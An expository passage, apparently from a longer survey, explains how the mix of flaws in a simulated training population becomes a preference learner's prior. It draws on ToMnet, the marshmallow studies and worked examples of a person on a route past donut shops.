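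Schwarzer and colleagues reran the test by Shah and colleagues with 5,000 training tasks, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for inferring rewards. Their network predicted a map of rewards from a map of the walls and the demonstrator's actions. Over 30 trials, it came close to the maximum score for all twelve types of demonstrator and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. They suspect that learning a planner and then working backward through it had been the bottleneck. Their result greatly weakens the earlier conclusion, since it shows that a learner can adapt to a flaw without relying on an imprecise planner. Their method doesn't help when no true rewards are available, which is the case that Algorithm 2 addresses.

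The method was also trained on demonstrators that controlled a simulated robot arm very badly. In one experiment, the demonstrator moved the arm in circles around the mirror image of the target. After the learner had seen 1,280 training tasks with this behavior, a policy trained on its inferred rewards closed 93 percent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 96 percent for a policy trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrator ended up farther from the target than they had started.

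The method had learned from its examples that demonstrators circle the point opposite the target, so it could undo the error. A learner that assumed demonstrators were sensible would have sent the arm to the wrong side. The method worked better with this kind of consistent error than with heavy random noise, because a learner can still infer the target from a consistent error.

The examples have to cover enough tasks and states, though. With only 80 tasks and 100 labeled states in each, the figure fell from 93 to 50 percent. When the labels missed some situations the arm could reach, the network sometimes mistakenly gave them high rewards, and the policy learned to reach them.

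Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method gives the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behavior. The proof requires new demonstrators to come from the same population as the training examples. A learner trained on arms that circle the target's mirror image would therefore misinterpret an arm that circles the target itself and send the robot to the opposite side.

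## How the training population becomes the learner's prior

Schwarzer and colleagues' network outputs a single answer, an average of the possible reward functions. A designer can instead train a network to assign a probability to each candidate reward function. This network learns its prior from simulated examples, without anyone specifying it. Training penalizes wrong answers, and the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule, with each flaw's prior probability equal to its share of the training population.

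### The proof

The simulator produces each training example in three steps. It first picks a flaw b, which can be "no flaw", with probability w_b, the share of that flaw in the population. It then picks a reward function R with probability p(R | b), which may depend on the flaw. Finally, it runs the agent and records its behavior t, which has probability p(t | R, b).

The network takes only t as input and assigns each candidate reward function R a probability q(R | t). Its penalty is the *log loss*, −log q(R | t) for the true R. This is 0 if the true R was given probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

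Of all the simulated agents that behave in way t, some fraction p(R | t) have the reward function R. The average loss is therefore

L(q) = E_t[ Σ_R p(R | t) · (−log q(R | t)) ]

L(q) = E_t[ H(p(· | t)) ] + E_t[ KL(p(· | t) ‖ q(· | t)) ]

E_t is an average over the behaviors that the population produces. H is the entropy, the uncertainty about R that remains even for someone who knows the population exactly, and training can't change it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_R p · log(p / q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p, and Bayes' rule gives

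q*(R | t) ∝ Σ_b w_b · p(R | b) · p(t | R, b)

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, proved a version of this argument for scientific simulators, and Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave one for networks that learn to make predictions from artificial datasets.

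To apply the proof to the rug world, suppose a designer simulates 1,000 walkers in the proportions used earlier, of whom 800 don't mind the rug, 200 dislike it, and a quarter of each group imagines the cupboard. The 400 who go down are the 200 who dislike the rug and the 200 who don't mind it but imagine the cupboard. If the network assigns a 50 percent probability to a dislike of the rug, its average loss on these 400 is 0.693, the lowest possible. If it assigns 80 percent, the loss is 0.916, and the extra 0.223 is the KL divergence. Training pushes the network toward 50 percent entirely because of how many walkers of each kind are in the data, since the network is never given a cupboard or the 25 percent figure.

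### What each term means for the designer

The last term, p(t | R, b), is the planner that the designer programmed, and it determines which flaws can explain a given act. The share w_b determines how much prior weight the learner gives each of those explanations. A designer who includes equal numbers of every flaw for convenience trains the learner to assume that all of them are equally common.

The middle term, p(R | b), is easier to overlook. If a designer gives every impatient agent a love of donuts and every patient agent a love of vegetables, the network will treat any sign of impatience as evidence that a person loves donuts, even if the person has never been near a donut shop.

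The pairing can matter as much as the shares. Keep the 1,000 walkers, with 200 who dislike the rug and 250 who imagine the cupboard, but change who imagines it:

| Who imagines the cupboard | Walkers who go down | Share of them who dislike the rug |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of each group | 400 | 50% |
| All 200 who dislike the rug and 50 others | 250 | 80% |
| 250 who don't mind the rug | 450 | 44% |

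Evans and colleagues avoided accidental links between preferences and flaws by treating the two as independent. That assumption could still be wrong, since people who put off their work, for instance, may really want different things from people who don't.

A network trained only on behavior and rewards, without flaw labels, still accounts for the demonstrators' flaws because the formula sums over the possible flaws b.

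### Doing the work in advance

Evans and colleagues' program solves a planning problem for every agent on its list. A trained network instead does most of its computation during training, then makes inferences about new people almost immediately. This approach is called *amortized inference*. On one prediction problem with no exact solution, Müller and colleagues' network was more than 200 times as fast as a common approximation, at least 1,000 times as fast as a standard sampling method, and more accurate than both. *Differentiable User Models* (2022) applies amortized inference to simulated users built from cognitive models, so that a program can predict a user's next action while the user is still working.

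The designer only needs to be able to sample from the population, so the method is practical even for complicated planners whose probabilities nobody can write down. But this also lets a designer set a prior without ever examining it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, a 2023 paper on networks trained across many tasks, describes such training data as implicitly generated by a Bayesian mixture that depends on the details of the training setup.

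The faster method is less flexible because the prior is now part of the network's weights. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) notes that any change to a cognitive model's parameters or structure normally requires retraining the network. A change in the shares alone can take less computation. *PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that multiplying a posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescaling, gives the posterior under the new prior.

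To use this for flaws, a designer has to train the network to report the flaw along with the reward function. For a walker who goes down, such a network would give these probabilities:

| Explanation | Cupboard share of 25% | Multiply by | Cupboard share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the rug, no cupboard | 37.5% | 0.99 / 0.75 = 1.32 | 95% |
| Dislikes the rug, imagines the cupboard | 12.5% | 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 | 1% |
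| Doesn't mind the rug, imagines the cupboard | 50% | 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 | 4% |

The probability of a dislike rises from 50 to 96 percent, the same value a network trained on the new population would give. If the network had output only the reward function, it would have merged the first two rows, making this correction impossible.

The same trick lets a designer overrepresent a rare flaw in training, so that the network sees enough examples of it, and restore the intended share afterwards. Papamakarios and Murray's proof covers this case, in which the training examples come from a different distribution than the intended prior. Multiplying can't add a flaw whose training share was zero, and Yang and colleagues caution that the new prior must stay where the old one had reasonable probability, because the network learned little about anything else.

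### A network that models other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) provides the main experimental evidence that when a network is trained on simulated agents, their population becomes its prior. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others want and believe. The paper's network, ToMnet, watches an agent in a grid world and predicts what the agent will do next.

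ToMnet has an input for the kind of agent that is acting, which Shah and colleagues' learned planner lacked. Its *character net* compresses the agent's behavior in past episodes into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A *mental state net* does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A *prediction net* combines both lists with a map of the current grid to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take, and where it will spend its time.

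The network's weights are the same for every agent, so they can hold only what the training agents have in common. Anything specific to one agent has to go through the embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues call these two parts the *general* and the *agent-specific* theory of mind, and compare them to a prior and a posterior.

The researchers first tested ToMnet on simple agents for which the exact Bayesian answer was easy to calculate. Each agent had fixed probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and chose among them at random, regardless of its position. These probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the numbers tend to be. When α is 0.01, an agent nearly always repeats one action, and when α is 3, it uses all five fairly often. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for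 each value of α, using 1,000 agents drawn with that value.

If an agent has taken an act n_a times in n observations, the exact probability that it takes that act next is (n_a + α) / (n + 5α). This gives:

| Times the agent took the act, with no other acts seen | Population with α = 0.01 | Population with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% |

ToMnet's predictions closely followed the exact answers. The two networks differed only in the agents in their training data. After seeing an agent step left once, the first network was almost sure it would step left again, while the second barely changed its prediction.

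Each network did worse on the other's population, by about as much as the exact calculation predicted. The formula also shows that, after one observation, applying the α = 0.01 prior to the erratic agents adds about 1.9 to the average log loss, while applying the α = 3 prior to the consistent agents adds about 1.2. The first increase is larger because log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

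The researchers also trained a network on both populations together. It learned that agents come in two kinds and adjusted its predictions to the kind it seemed to be observing. In an equal mix, the probability that an agent is the consistent kind is still 50 percent after its first act, because both kinds are equally likely to begin with any given act. That probability rises to 79 percent if the agent repeats the act and falls to 5 percent if it does something else. A designer who mixes several flaws in one population relies on the same process, in which the learner infers an agent's type and its individual traits at the same time.

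Rabinowitz and colleagues write that none of this should be surprising, given what was already known about neural networks and Bayesian inference. More recent results with larger networks are consistent with theirs. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a small mixture of priors and found that its estimates were very close to the exact ones.

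### Favorite objects and expensive steps

The next agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. Each step reduced an agent's reward by 0.01, and the agents planned perfectly by value iteration. Even before ToMnet had observed a particular agent, it predicted sensible behavior for the population, such as moving out of corners or taking the only object within reach.

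The researchers then gave 20 percent of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per step, so these agents usually took the closest object. One past episode was often enough for ToMnet to distinguish the two groups. If the agent had walked a long way to an orange object, the network predicted that the agent would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, which was green, the network mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object again, whatever its color.

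The learner's inferences depend on the 20 percent share of agents with a high step penalty. Suppose these agents always take the nearest object, while agents with a low penalty always take their favorite, which is also the nearest about a quarter of the time. Seeing an agent take the nearest object then raises the probability that it has a high penalty from 20 to 50 percent. If only 5 percent of the population had a high penalty, the probability would rise to just 17 percent, and a color preference would remain the more likely explanation.

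However, an agent that avoids walking because its reward function heavily penalizes each step isn't making a mistake. The experiment shows that ToMnet can separate two parts of a reward function, which is similar to separating a preference from a flaw, but not the same problem.

In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents with real limitations and tested it on 120 others. The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each was blind, sighted without memory, or sighted with memory. The full ToMnet had an average log loss of 0.73 when predicting an agent's next action, compared with 1.12 for a version that had only general knowledge because it lacked the character and mental state nets. When the researchers gave the full version a different agent's character embedding, its loss rose to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 it would get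 by treating all five actions as equally likely.

ToMnet's embedding of a blind agent contained no information about the agent's favorite object, because the agent couldn't see the objects and its path didn't depend on which one it wanted. The network therefore relied on its prior. The same would happen with any flaw severe enough to hide a preference, and the learner's answer would then depend almost entirely on the rewards the designer gave to agents with that flaw.

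ToMnet also revealed a division that its designers hadn't known about. The sighted agents without memory formed two clusters, one that followed walls clockwise and another that followed them counterclockwise. Reinforcement learning had produced both habits in the population, in proportions that nobody had chosen.

### Agents that act on false beliefs

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with the Sally-Anne test. A child watches Sally put away a marble and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look where she left it.

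In Rabinowitz and colleagues' version, an agent could see only a five-by-five window around itself and had to visit a star before collecting its favorite object. When it reached the star, the four objects had a 10 percent chance of instantly swapping places. The agent became much less likely to return to its favorite object's old location if the swap happened in view, but still headed there if the swap happened out of view.

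ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including every swap, but it still predicted that agents who hadn't seen a swap would head for the old location and correct their course later. However, it didn't learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them. A network trained on agents with different fields of view also inferred from past behavior how far each agent could see.

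The most surprising result was that a network trained without any swaps made predictions that showed the same pattern. In its training data, any object that an agent had seen was still where the agent had seen it, so predicting that agents follow the real location would have given the same loss as predicting that they follow the remembered one. The network therefore succeeded on this test because of how it happened to generalize, and the proof doesn't guarantee that another network would do the same.

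Predicting where an agent will go also doesn't require a clear representation of its beliefs. Ho and Griffiths cite other research in which standard neural networks had trouble representing false beliefs explicitly, because they didn't distinguish between how things appear and how they are. In a further experiment, ToMnet did learn to report what agents believed, but only after training on belief reports from the agents themselves. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method would scale, since nobody can directly access other people's beliefs.

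### From predicted acts to inferred rewards

ToMnet was trained to predict behavior, so its results support the formula only indirectly. The same proof applies to a network that predicts an agent's next action. The best such network averages over every combination of reward function and flaw, weighted by the posterior, but it never has to identify the correct one. Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can predict behavior well while inferring meaningless rewards.

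The agents aren't models of people either. Some acted at random, some planned perfectly, and others were neural networks that had learned to navigate a maze. None discounted hyperbolically or underestimated how long a task would take.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It studies language models trained on simulated travelers in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveler wanted. Each traveler has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and always picks the flight that best fits them.

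A model trained on the travelers' true choices matched the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant 69 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Another model, trained on the assistant's own recommendations, matched them 84 percent of the time. Part of the gap may come from the different training targets, because the flight with the highest expected value isn't always the one the traveler is most likely to pick. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first model's internal activity contained more information about the traveler's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

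### Where a finite network falls short

The proof describes the best possible network. An actual network reaches that optimum only if its weights can represent it and training finds the right values. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured how close networks get to this optimum when they train on artificial tables of data and predict missing entries. The networks came very close to a careful approximation of the exact answer. Most of the remaining error fell on a small share of inputs, probably those that were rare in training.

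The error due to limited data fell roughly 30- to 50-fold as the number of training datasets grew. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the rate at which separately trained copies of the same network disagreed fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent. Averaging several copies improved the predictions, and high disagreement among them can indicate that an answer is unreliable.

If this applies to preference learners, they would be less likely to infer a flaw that few simulated demonstrators have, for two reasons. The flaw's low prior makes it a less likely explanation, which is appropriate if the flaw really is rare. The network may also be worse at recognizing the flaw because few training examples show it.

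Hülskamp and colleagues also separate this kind of error from two others. One remains even for an exact Bayesian learner, because a few observations leave the answer uncertain. The other arises when the training population differs from the cases the network is later used on. A bigger network can reduce only the gap between its answers and the exact Bayesian answers for its training population. If that population has the wrong mix of flaws, a better network will reproduce the wrong prior more accurately.

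A trained network and an exact calculation differ more when the simulator is wrong. An exact method still returns the posterior for the model it was given, so a researcher can at least say which assumptions led to the answer. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) warns that a trained network can depart from that posterior and give an answer that no coherent use of Bayes' rule would produce. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) explains that an observation far outside what the simulator usually produces forces the network to extrapolate.

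*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) reduces the problem by learning how real observations differ from simulated ones. The method needs many real observations but doesn't need them labeled with correct answers, which makes it attractive for studying people. Unlabeled behavior could show that people walk around the rug more often than the simulated walkers do, but it couldn't show why they do it.

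## How the mix of flaws decides what is read as a mistake

An invented example shows how far the shares alone can move a learner's answer. Its probabilities are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

A person sets out along a road that leads to a vegetarian cafe. Near the start, in a side street, there is a donut shop. The person walks past the side street, reaches a second donut shop on the road itself and goes in. The training population contains three kinds of agent, and each kind takes this route with the following probability:

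| Kind of agent | If it prefers the cafe | If it prefers donuts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unaware of the near shop | 0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A naive discounter who prefers the cafe heads for it but gives in to temptation on reaching the second donut shop. A donut lover who is unaware of the near shop walks to the second because it is the only one they know. One participant in a study by Evans and colleagues explained a similar walk this way, saying that the agent "did not know there was a closer location". Noisy agents take the route by accident. The zeros mark two kinds of agent that would take a different route: a naive discounter who prefers donuts would turn into the side street, and an unaware agent who prefers the cafe would walk on to it.

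Two designers train a learner each. Learner N's population is 50 percent naive, 10 percent unaware and 40 percent noisy. Learner U's is 10 percent naive, 50 percent unaware and 40 percent noisy. In both populations, half the agents of each kind prefer the cafe. Adding up over the flaws gives

odds of cafe to donuts = (0.30 · naive + 0.02 · noisy) / (0.30 · unaware + 0.02 · noisy)

where each word stands for that kind's share. For Learner N this is 0.158 / 0.038, or about 4 to 1. The full answers are:

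| Explanation | Learner N | Learner U |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the cafe, gave in to temptation | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Prefers donuts, didn't know about the near shop | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prefers the cafe, random error | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prefers donuts, random error | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Total for preferring the cafe** | **0.81** | **0.19** |

Learner N treats the donut as the mistake and the walk toward the cafe as evidence of what the person wants, while Learner U treats the walk past the near shop as the mistake and the donut as the evidence. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same walk. An assistant relying on Learner N might suggest a route that avoids the second shop, while one relying on Learner U would point out the shop in the side street.

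### Watching the same walk again

Suppose the person takes the same route every day. After n walks, the learner multiplies each probability by itself n times:

odds = (0.30ⁿ · naive + 0.02ⁿ · noisy) / (0.30ⁿ · unaware + 0.02ⁿ · noisy)

Since 0.02ⁿ shrinks much faster than 0.30ⁿ, the noisy agents soon have almost no effect on the answers. The answers then depend almost entirely on the ratio of naive to unaware agents, which is 5 to 1 for Learner N and 1 to 5 for Learner U, so they approach 0.83 and 0.17. Two walks bring Learner N within half a percentage point of its limit, and further walks would barely change its answer.

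The extra data does teach both learners that the person isn't noisy. The possibility of noise had been pulling their answers toward an even split. If Learner N's population were 90 percent noisy, with the same 5 to 1 ratio among the rest, then after one walk it would give the cafe a probability of only 0.65. Once the learners rule out noise, their answers depend only on the ratio the designer chose.

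### Telling the person about the near shop

Now someone tells the person about the shop in the side street. A naive discounter who prefers the cafe still takes the old route with probability 0.30. For the unaware agents, who prefer donuts, the probability falls to 0.02, because they have little reason to walk past a closer shop once they know about it.

If the person takes the old route again, Learner N's probability for the cafe rises to 0.98 and Learner U's rises from 0.19 to 0.74. Both learners now infer that the person wants the cafe and that the donut was the mistake. A second repeat would raise Learner U's probability to 0.98 as well.

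The person might instead turn into the side street. Suppose 90 percent of informed donut lovers would make that turn, but only 2 percent of naive discounters who prefer the cafe would. Ignoring the noisy agents, Learner N's odds shift from 5 to 1 for the cafe to 9 to 1 against it, which changes the act it classifies as the mistake.

For any two explanations A and B, the rule is:

odds after = (share of A / share of B) × (probability of the behavior under A / probability under B)

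If both explanations give the behavior the same probability, the last ratio is 1 and the answer depends only on the shares, however often the behavior occurs. Otherwise, each new observation multiplies the odds again, and the shares quickly matter less. Each informed repeat of the old route is 15 times as likely from the naive discounter as from the donut lover, so one repeat outweighs shares of 1 to 5, and three would outweigh shares of 1 to 1,000. If the ratio were only 1.1, it would take 17 repeats to outweigh shares of 1 to 5.

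Sometimes behavior alone is enough to tell apart the possible explanations for a mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. An observer might think it was a slip if the person turns back after one step, but a failure to plan is more likely if they only turn back at the bus stop. In other cases, observation can't distinguish the explanations, as Biechy and colleagues proved for users with a fixed misperception of their rewards. Someone then has to change what the person knows or can do.

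### Questions that separate goals from beliefs

An experimenter can also choose questions for which the explanations predict different answers. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies people who compare short paths that a robot might take across a grid. Suppose a person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person will prefer a path that ends at the left edge. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

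Marklund and Van Roy score a path in a way that leaves room for the false belief:

score = total reward along the path + V(last square)

V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of how much reward will follow. A square's reward counts whenever the path crosses it, but V counts only where the path ends. Someone who actually liked the left edge would prefer paths that cross it even without stopping there, while someone who thought it was a shortcut would favor it only when the path ends there. With enough comparisons involving both kinds of path, the learner can tell these people apart.

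Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices from each person to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning went faster when both paths in a comparison ended on the same square, because V then cancels out and the false belief can't affect the choice.

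The learner could tell the two explanations apart without a prior over false beliefs because they predicted different choices. But it knew the exact formula the simulated people used to choose, and nobody knows that formula for real people. A real person's daily walk also doesn't include such a convenient set of comparisons.

### Giving up on a delayed reward

The marshmallow test presents the same ambiguity with real children. An adult offers a child one marshmallow now, or two if the child can wait until the adult returns. In earlier studies, children waited about six minutes on average, and psychologists have often taken short waits as a sign of weak self-control. A naive discounter would start to wait and then give in, but so would a child who starts to doubt that the adult will bring the second marshmallow.

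Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, separated these explanations by changing what the children believed. They randomly assigned 28 children aged three to five to a reliable or an unreliable researcher. Before the test, the researcher twice asked the child to wait for something better, first new art supplies in place of worn crayons and then large stickers in place of a small one. The reliable researcher brought the promised items, while the unreliable one came back without them and apologized for making a mistake.

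The children then waited an average of 12 minutes for the second marshmallow if the researcher had been reliable, and 3 minutes if not. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the unreliable group. The children were assigned to the groups at random, so it's unlikely that one group simply had more self-control. Kidd and colleagues also compared how contented the children looked, how much they smiled and how much they fidgeted, and found no sign that a difference in mood explained the result. They don't conclude that self-control is irrelevant, and five children in the reliable group still ate the marshmallow early.

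*Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* later found the same effect. Children waited about 12 minutes in the baseline condition, about 9 after broken commitments that had led to bad outcomes, and under 7 after broken commitments that had led to good outcomes. Disappointment would not explain why the children with good outcomes waited the shortest time.

A designer can base a simulated population on Kidd and colleagues' counts, although 28 children give only rough figures. A child who trusts the adult eats early 5 times in 14, and a child who doesn't trust the adult does so 13 times in 14. If the designer makes 10 percent of the simulated children distrustful, a learner that sees a child eat early assigns a 22 percent probability to that child being distrustful. If the designer makes half of them distrustful, the probability is 72 percent. Both learners could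 infer that the child wanted two marshmallows and still respond differently, since a child who can't resist may need the marshmallow out of sight, and a distrustful child needs an adult who keeps promises.

Giving up can also be the best thing to do. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, gave 40 adults at a shopping mall ten minutes to earn as much as they could. Participants could wait an unknown time for 15 cents or take 1 cent at once and start again.

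For half of them, the delay before the money arrived was equally likely to be any length up to 12 seconds. Someone who has already waited 8 seconds then has at most 4 left, so the best policy is always to wait. For the others, a quarter of the delays were shorter than 0.8 seconds, half were shorter than 3.6, three quarters were shorter than 15.9, and the longest were 90. Someone who has already waited 3.6 seconds then has an even chance of waiting at least another 12.3, and the best policy is to give up somewhere between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds.

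McGuire and Kable measured willingness to wait on a scale from 0 to 11 seconds. The median was 9.73 in the group that could earn more by waiting and 3.34 in the group that could earn more by giving up early. The groups began to differ within about a minute. The second group earned a median of $7.29, against about $11.25 for the best policy, so they had adjusted in the right direction but had not found the best time to stop.

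A learner trained only on naive discounters would treat every one of those early exits as a mistake. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) reports similar experiments and notes that people usually interpret such reversals as unstable preferences or failures of self-control. Outside the laboratory, people do seem to expect the kind of delay that justifies giving up. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* found that, in several everyday settings, the longer people had already waited, the longer they predicted the remaining wait would be.

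### Smoking while wishing to quit

In a talk of the same title, Kable applies this idea to people who quit smoking and relapse, abandon a diet, or join a gym and rarely go. Behavioral economists usually model them as naive discounters. On the alternative account, someone who expected to feel better within two weeks of quitting but still doesn't after six may reasonably conclude that the benefit is a long way off. Both accounts predict the same relapse, so a learner that observed only the relapse would choose between them mainly by how common each was among the demonstrators it was trained on.

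Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

Suppose 30 percent of the simulated daily smokers in a training population are naive discounters who want to quit, and the other 70 percent enjoy smoking more than they mind the harm. Because both kinds smoke every day, after watching someone smoke for a year, the learner still assigns a 30 percent probability to that person wanting to quit, the same as at the start.

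What the smoker says could change this, but only if the designer also simulates how people talk. If 90 percent of smokers who want to quit would say so, and 30 percent of contented smokers would say the same because others expect it, the statement raises the probability that the smoker wants to quit from 30 to 56 percent. Asking every day wouldn't raise it much further, because a smoker who says it out of politeness today will probably say it again tomorrow. The 30 percent figure for contented smokers is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

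What people do can be more informative than what they say. A smoker who asks a friend to keep the cigarettes behaves like a sophisticated discounter, since a contented smoker would have no reason to ask. Refusing to hand them over is less informative, because a naive discounter who expects to quit tomorrow would also see no need for help.

### The prior over what people want

The designer sets the share of each flaw and also p(R | b), the distribution of rewards for demonstrators with each flaw. In the donut example, this was an even split between two preferences. In a larger world, designers often draw every reward uniformly from the same range, which looks neutral.

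Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine what they describe as the most popular reward prior in IRL, which gives equal weight to every reward function whose values lie between −1 and 1. They prove that in some environments this prior still makes certain policies more likely than others, both for demonstrators who plan perfectly and for Boltzmann-rational ones.

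Suppose, for example, that one street leads to a cafe that serves a single meal, and another leads to a food hall with two stalls. Only the three meals have rewards, and each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each meal is then the best one a third of the time, so the food hall is the right choice for two thirds of the population, only because it has more stalls.

The prior affects which acts the learner reads as mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of people wrongly believe that the food hall is closed, regardless of what they like to eat, and everyone else plans perfectly. If someone takes the street to the cafe, the probability that they would have preferred a meal at the food hall is 17 percent under the uniform prior and 9 percent under a prior that makes the two streets equally likely to be the right choice.

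Whether the uniform prior is wrong depends on how people's tastes are distributed. If those tastes were independent and evenly spread, more people would want to go to the food hall, and the learner would be right to expect that. Lazzati and Metelli object to the prior because they study the case where nobody knows the distribution, and the prior assumes one anyway.

Lazzati and Metelli's alternative prior gives equal weight to policies. It limits how much total reward a state can be worth and how much worse one act can be than the best one, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. If the demonstrator plans perfectly, the average of all the reward functions that fit the behavior is then equivalent, in the states the demonstrator visits, to R_π, the reward for whatever the person did in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. A learner that plans with this average repeats the demonstrator's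 acts wherever it can. The prior is also tied to one environment, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it may favor some policies in another. A designer who looks for a neutral prior therefore still has to make the choice.

The range of the rewards matters as well, and changing it can undo a careful choice of the shares of the flaws. Only a narrow band of cafe values leads a naive discounter to take the tempting road and give in. If a designer allows much higher values for the cafe, that band becomes a smaller part of the range. If this halves the 0.30 for naive discounters in the donut example, Learner N's probability for the cafe falls from 0.81 to 0.69, just as it would if the designer had halved the number of naive discounters relative to the other agents.

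### Evidence from people

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains learners on different mixes of human-like flaws and then tests them on real people. The claim that the mix determines how a learner interprets an action rests on the derivation from Bayes' rule and on simulated populations, such as those of Rabinowitz and colleagues.

Alanqary and colleagues come closest. In their model, an agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or slip when carrying out the plan. They removed one kind of error at a time, which amounts to setting its share of the mix to zero, and compared the inferences of each version of the model with those of people who watched the same agents.

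In one of their puzzles, an agent in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although the gem was now out of reach. The full model made the same inference. A Boltzmann-rational model instead shifted its estimate toward a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. It could not represent a failure to plan ahead, so it treated the result of that failure as evidence about the goal.

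Over 16 such videos, the full model's answers correlated at 0.87 with the average answers of 18 people, higher than any of the reduced models. It matched people best on planning failures. On simple slips, the models that allowed only slips did slightly better, perhaps because they included fewer other explanations. In a second experiment, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and sometimes misspelled it. Observers recognized "pear" from a tower that read "paer".

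These people watched animated agents, and nobody tried to infer the observers' own preferences. The researchers fitted each model's error rates to the observers' answers. The fitted rates therefore describe the mix of errors that people seem to expect in others, which may differ from the mix in their own behavior.

Horter and colleagues train a reward model on a designed mix of three biased answers to each unbiased one, but they keep that ratio fixed. Tests on people are scarce even for simpler questions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on anyone but themselves.

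Results from simulation may also understate how much the mix matters. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated participants wrote in more extreme and more consistent styles than real people, which made their preferences easier to infer. When behavior is clear and consistent, the evidence outweighs the shares quickly. In the donut example, an informed donut lover repeated the old route only 2 percent of the time, so one repeat brought Learner U to 0.74 for the cafe. Real people have habits and forget what they are told. If informed donut lovers repeated the route 15 percent of the time, the same observation would bring Learner U only to 0.29, and it would still read the walk past the near shop as the mistake.

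## What happens when a person's flaw is missing from the mix

A designer can also leave a flaw out altogether. Take the donut route again, with the same probabilities for each kind of agent, but with a population of 20 percent unaware agents, 80 percent noisy ones and no naive discounters. The person passes the side street and goes into the second donut shop. Only noisy agents now take this route while preferring the cafe, so the learner gives that preference a probability of

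(0.02 · 0.8) / (0.02 · 0.8 + 0.30 · 0.2 + 0.02 · 0.8) = 0.17

Someone then tells the person about the near shop, and the person takes the old route again. The same repeat moved Learner U from 0.19 to 0.74, but this learner stays at 0.17. Every kind of agent in its population repeats the route with the same probability, 0.02, so the repeat doesn't favor any of them. Giving even 1 percent of the population to naive discounters, at the expense of the noisy agents, changes the outcome:

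| Informed repeats | No naive discounters | 1% naive discounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Evidence multiplies an explanation's share, and it can't raise a share of zero.

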